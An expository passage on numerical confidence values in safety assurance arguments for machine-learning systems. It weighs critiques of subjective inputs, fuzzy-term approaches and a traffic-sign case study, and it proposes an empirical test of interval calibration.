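A final confidence of 0.94 looks like a measurement even if somebody guessed one of its inputs. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that numerical methods depend on reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, so they are also subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) states that problems with interpretation, subjectivity and trustworthiness have limited the use of such methods.

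One reply is that arguments without numbers contain the same judgements but make them harder to see. Engineers often draw an assurance argument as a diagram of claims and evidence. Herd and colleagues point out that the usual notation leaves experts to decide how to combine several pieces of evidence and whether they depend on one another. With a formula, a critic can change a doubtful input and see how the result changes. In the traffic-sign study, for example, the result depends far more on the assumed coverage than on the measured calibration, so a developer could reasonably decide to improve the coverage of the test data first.

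Diemert and Weber let engineers use deliberately vague terms to express their confidence, and a program then combines these terms. This avoids false precision in the inputs, but the engineers still have to choose the terms and the rules for combining them.

Neither reply shows that a combined confidence of 0.94 is correct. Herd and Burton call for empirical studies of how well their distributions capture the statistical uncertainty. A study could apply the method to many networks with small test sets, then measure each network's recall on a much larger set from the intended operating domain. If the method's 95% intervals contained the recall on the larger set for about 95% of the networks, engineers would have a reason to trust the intervals.
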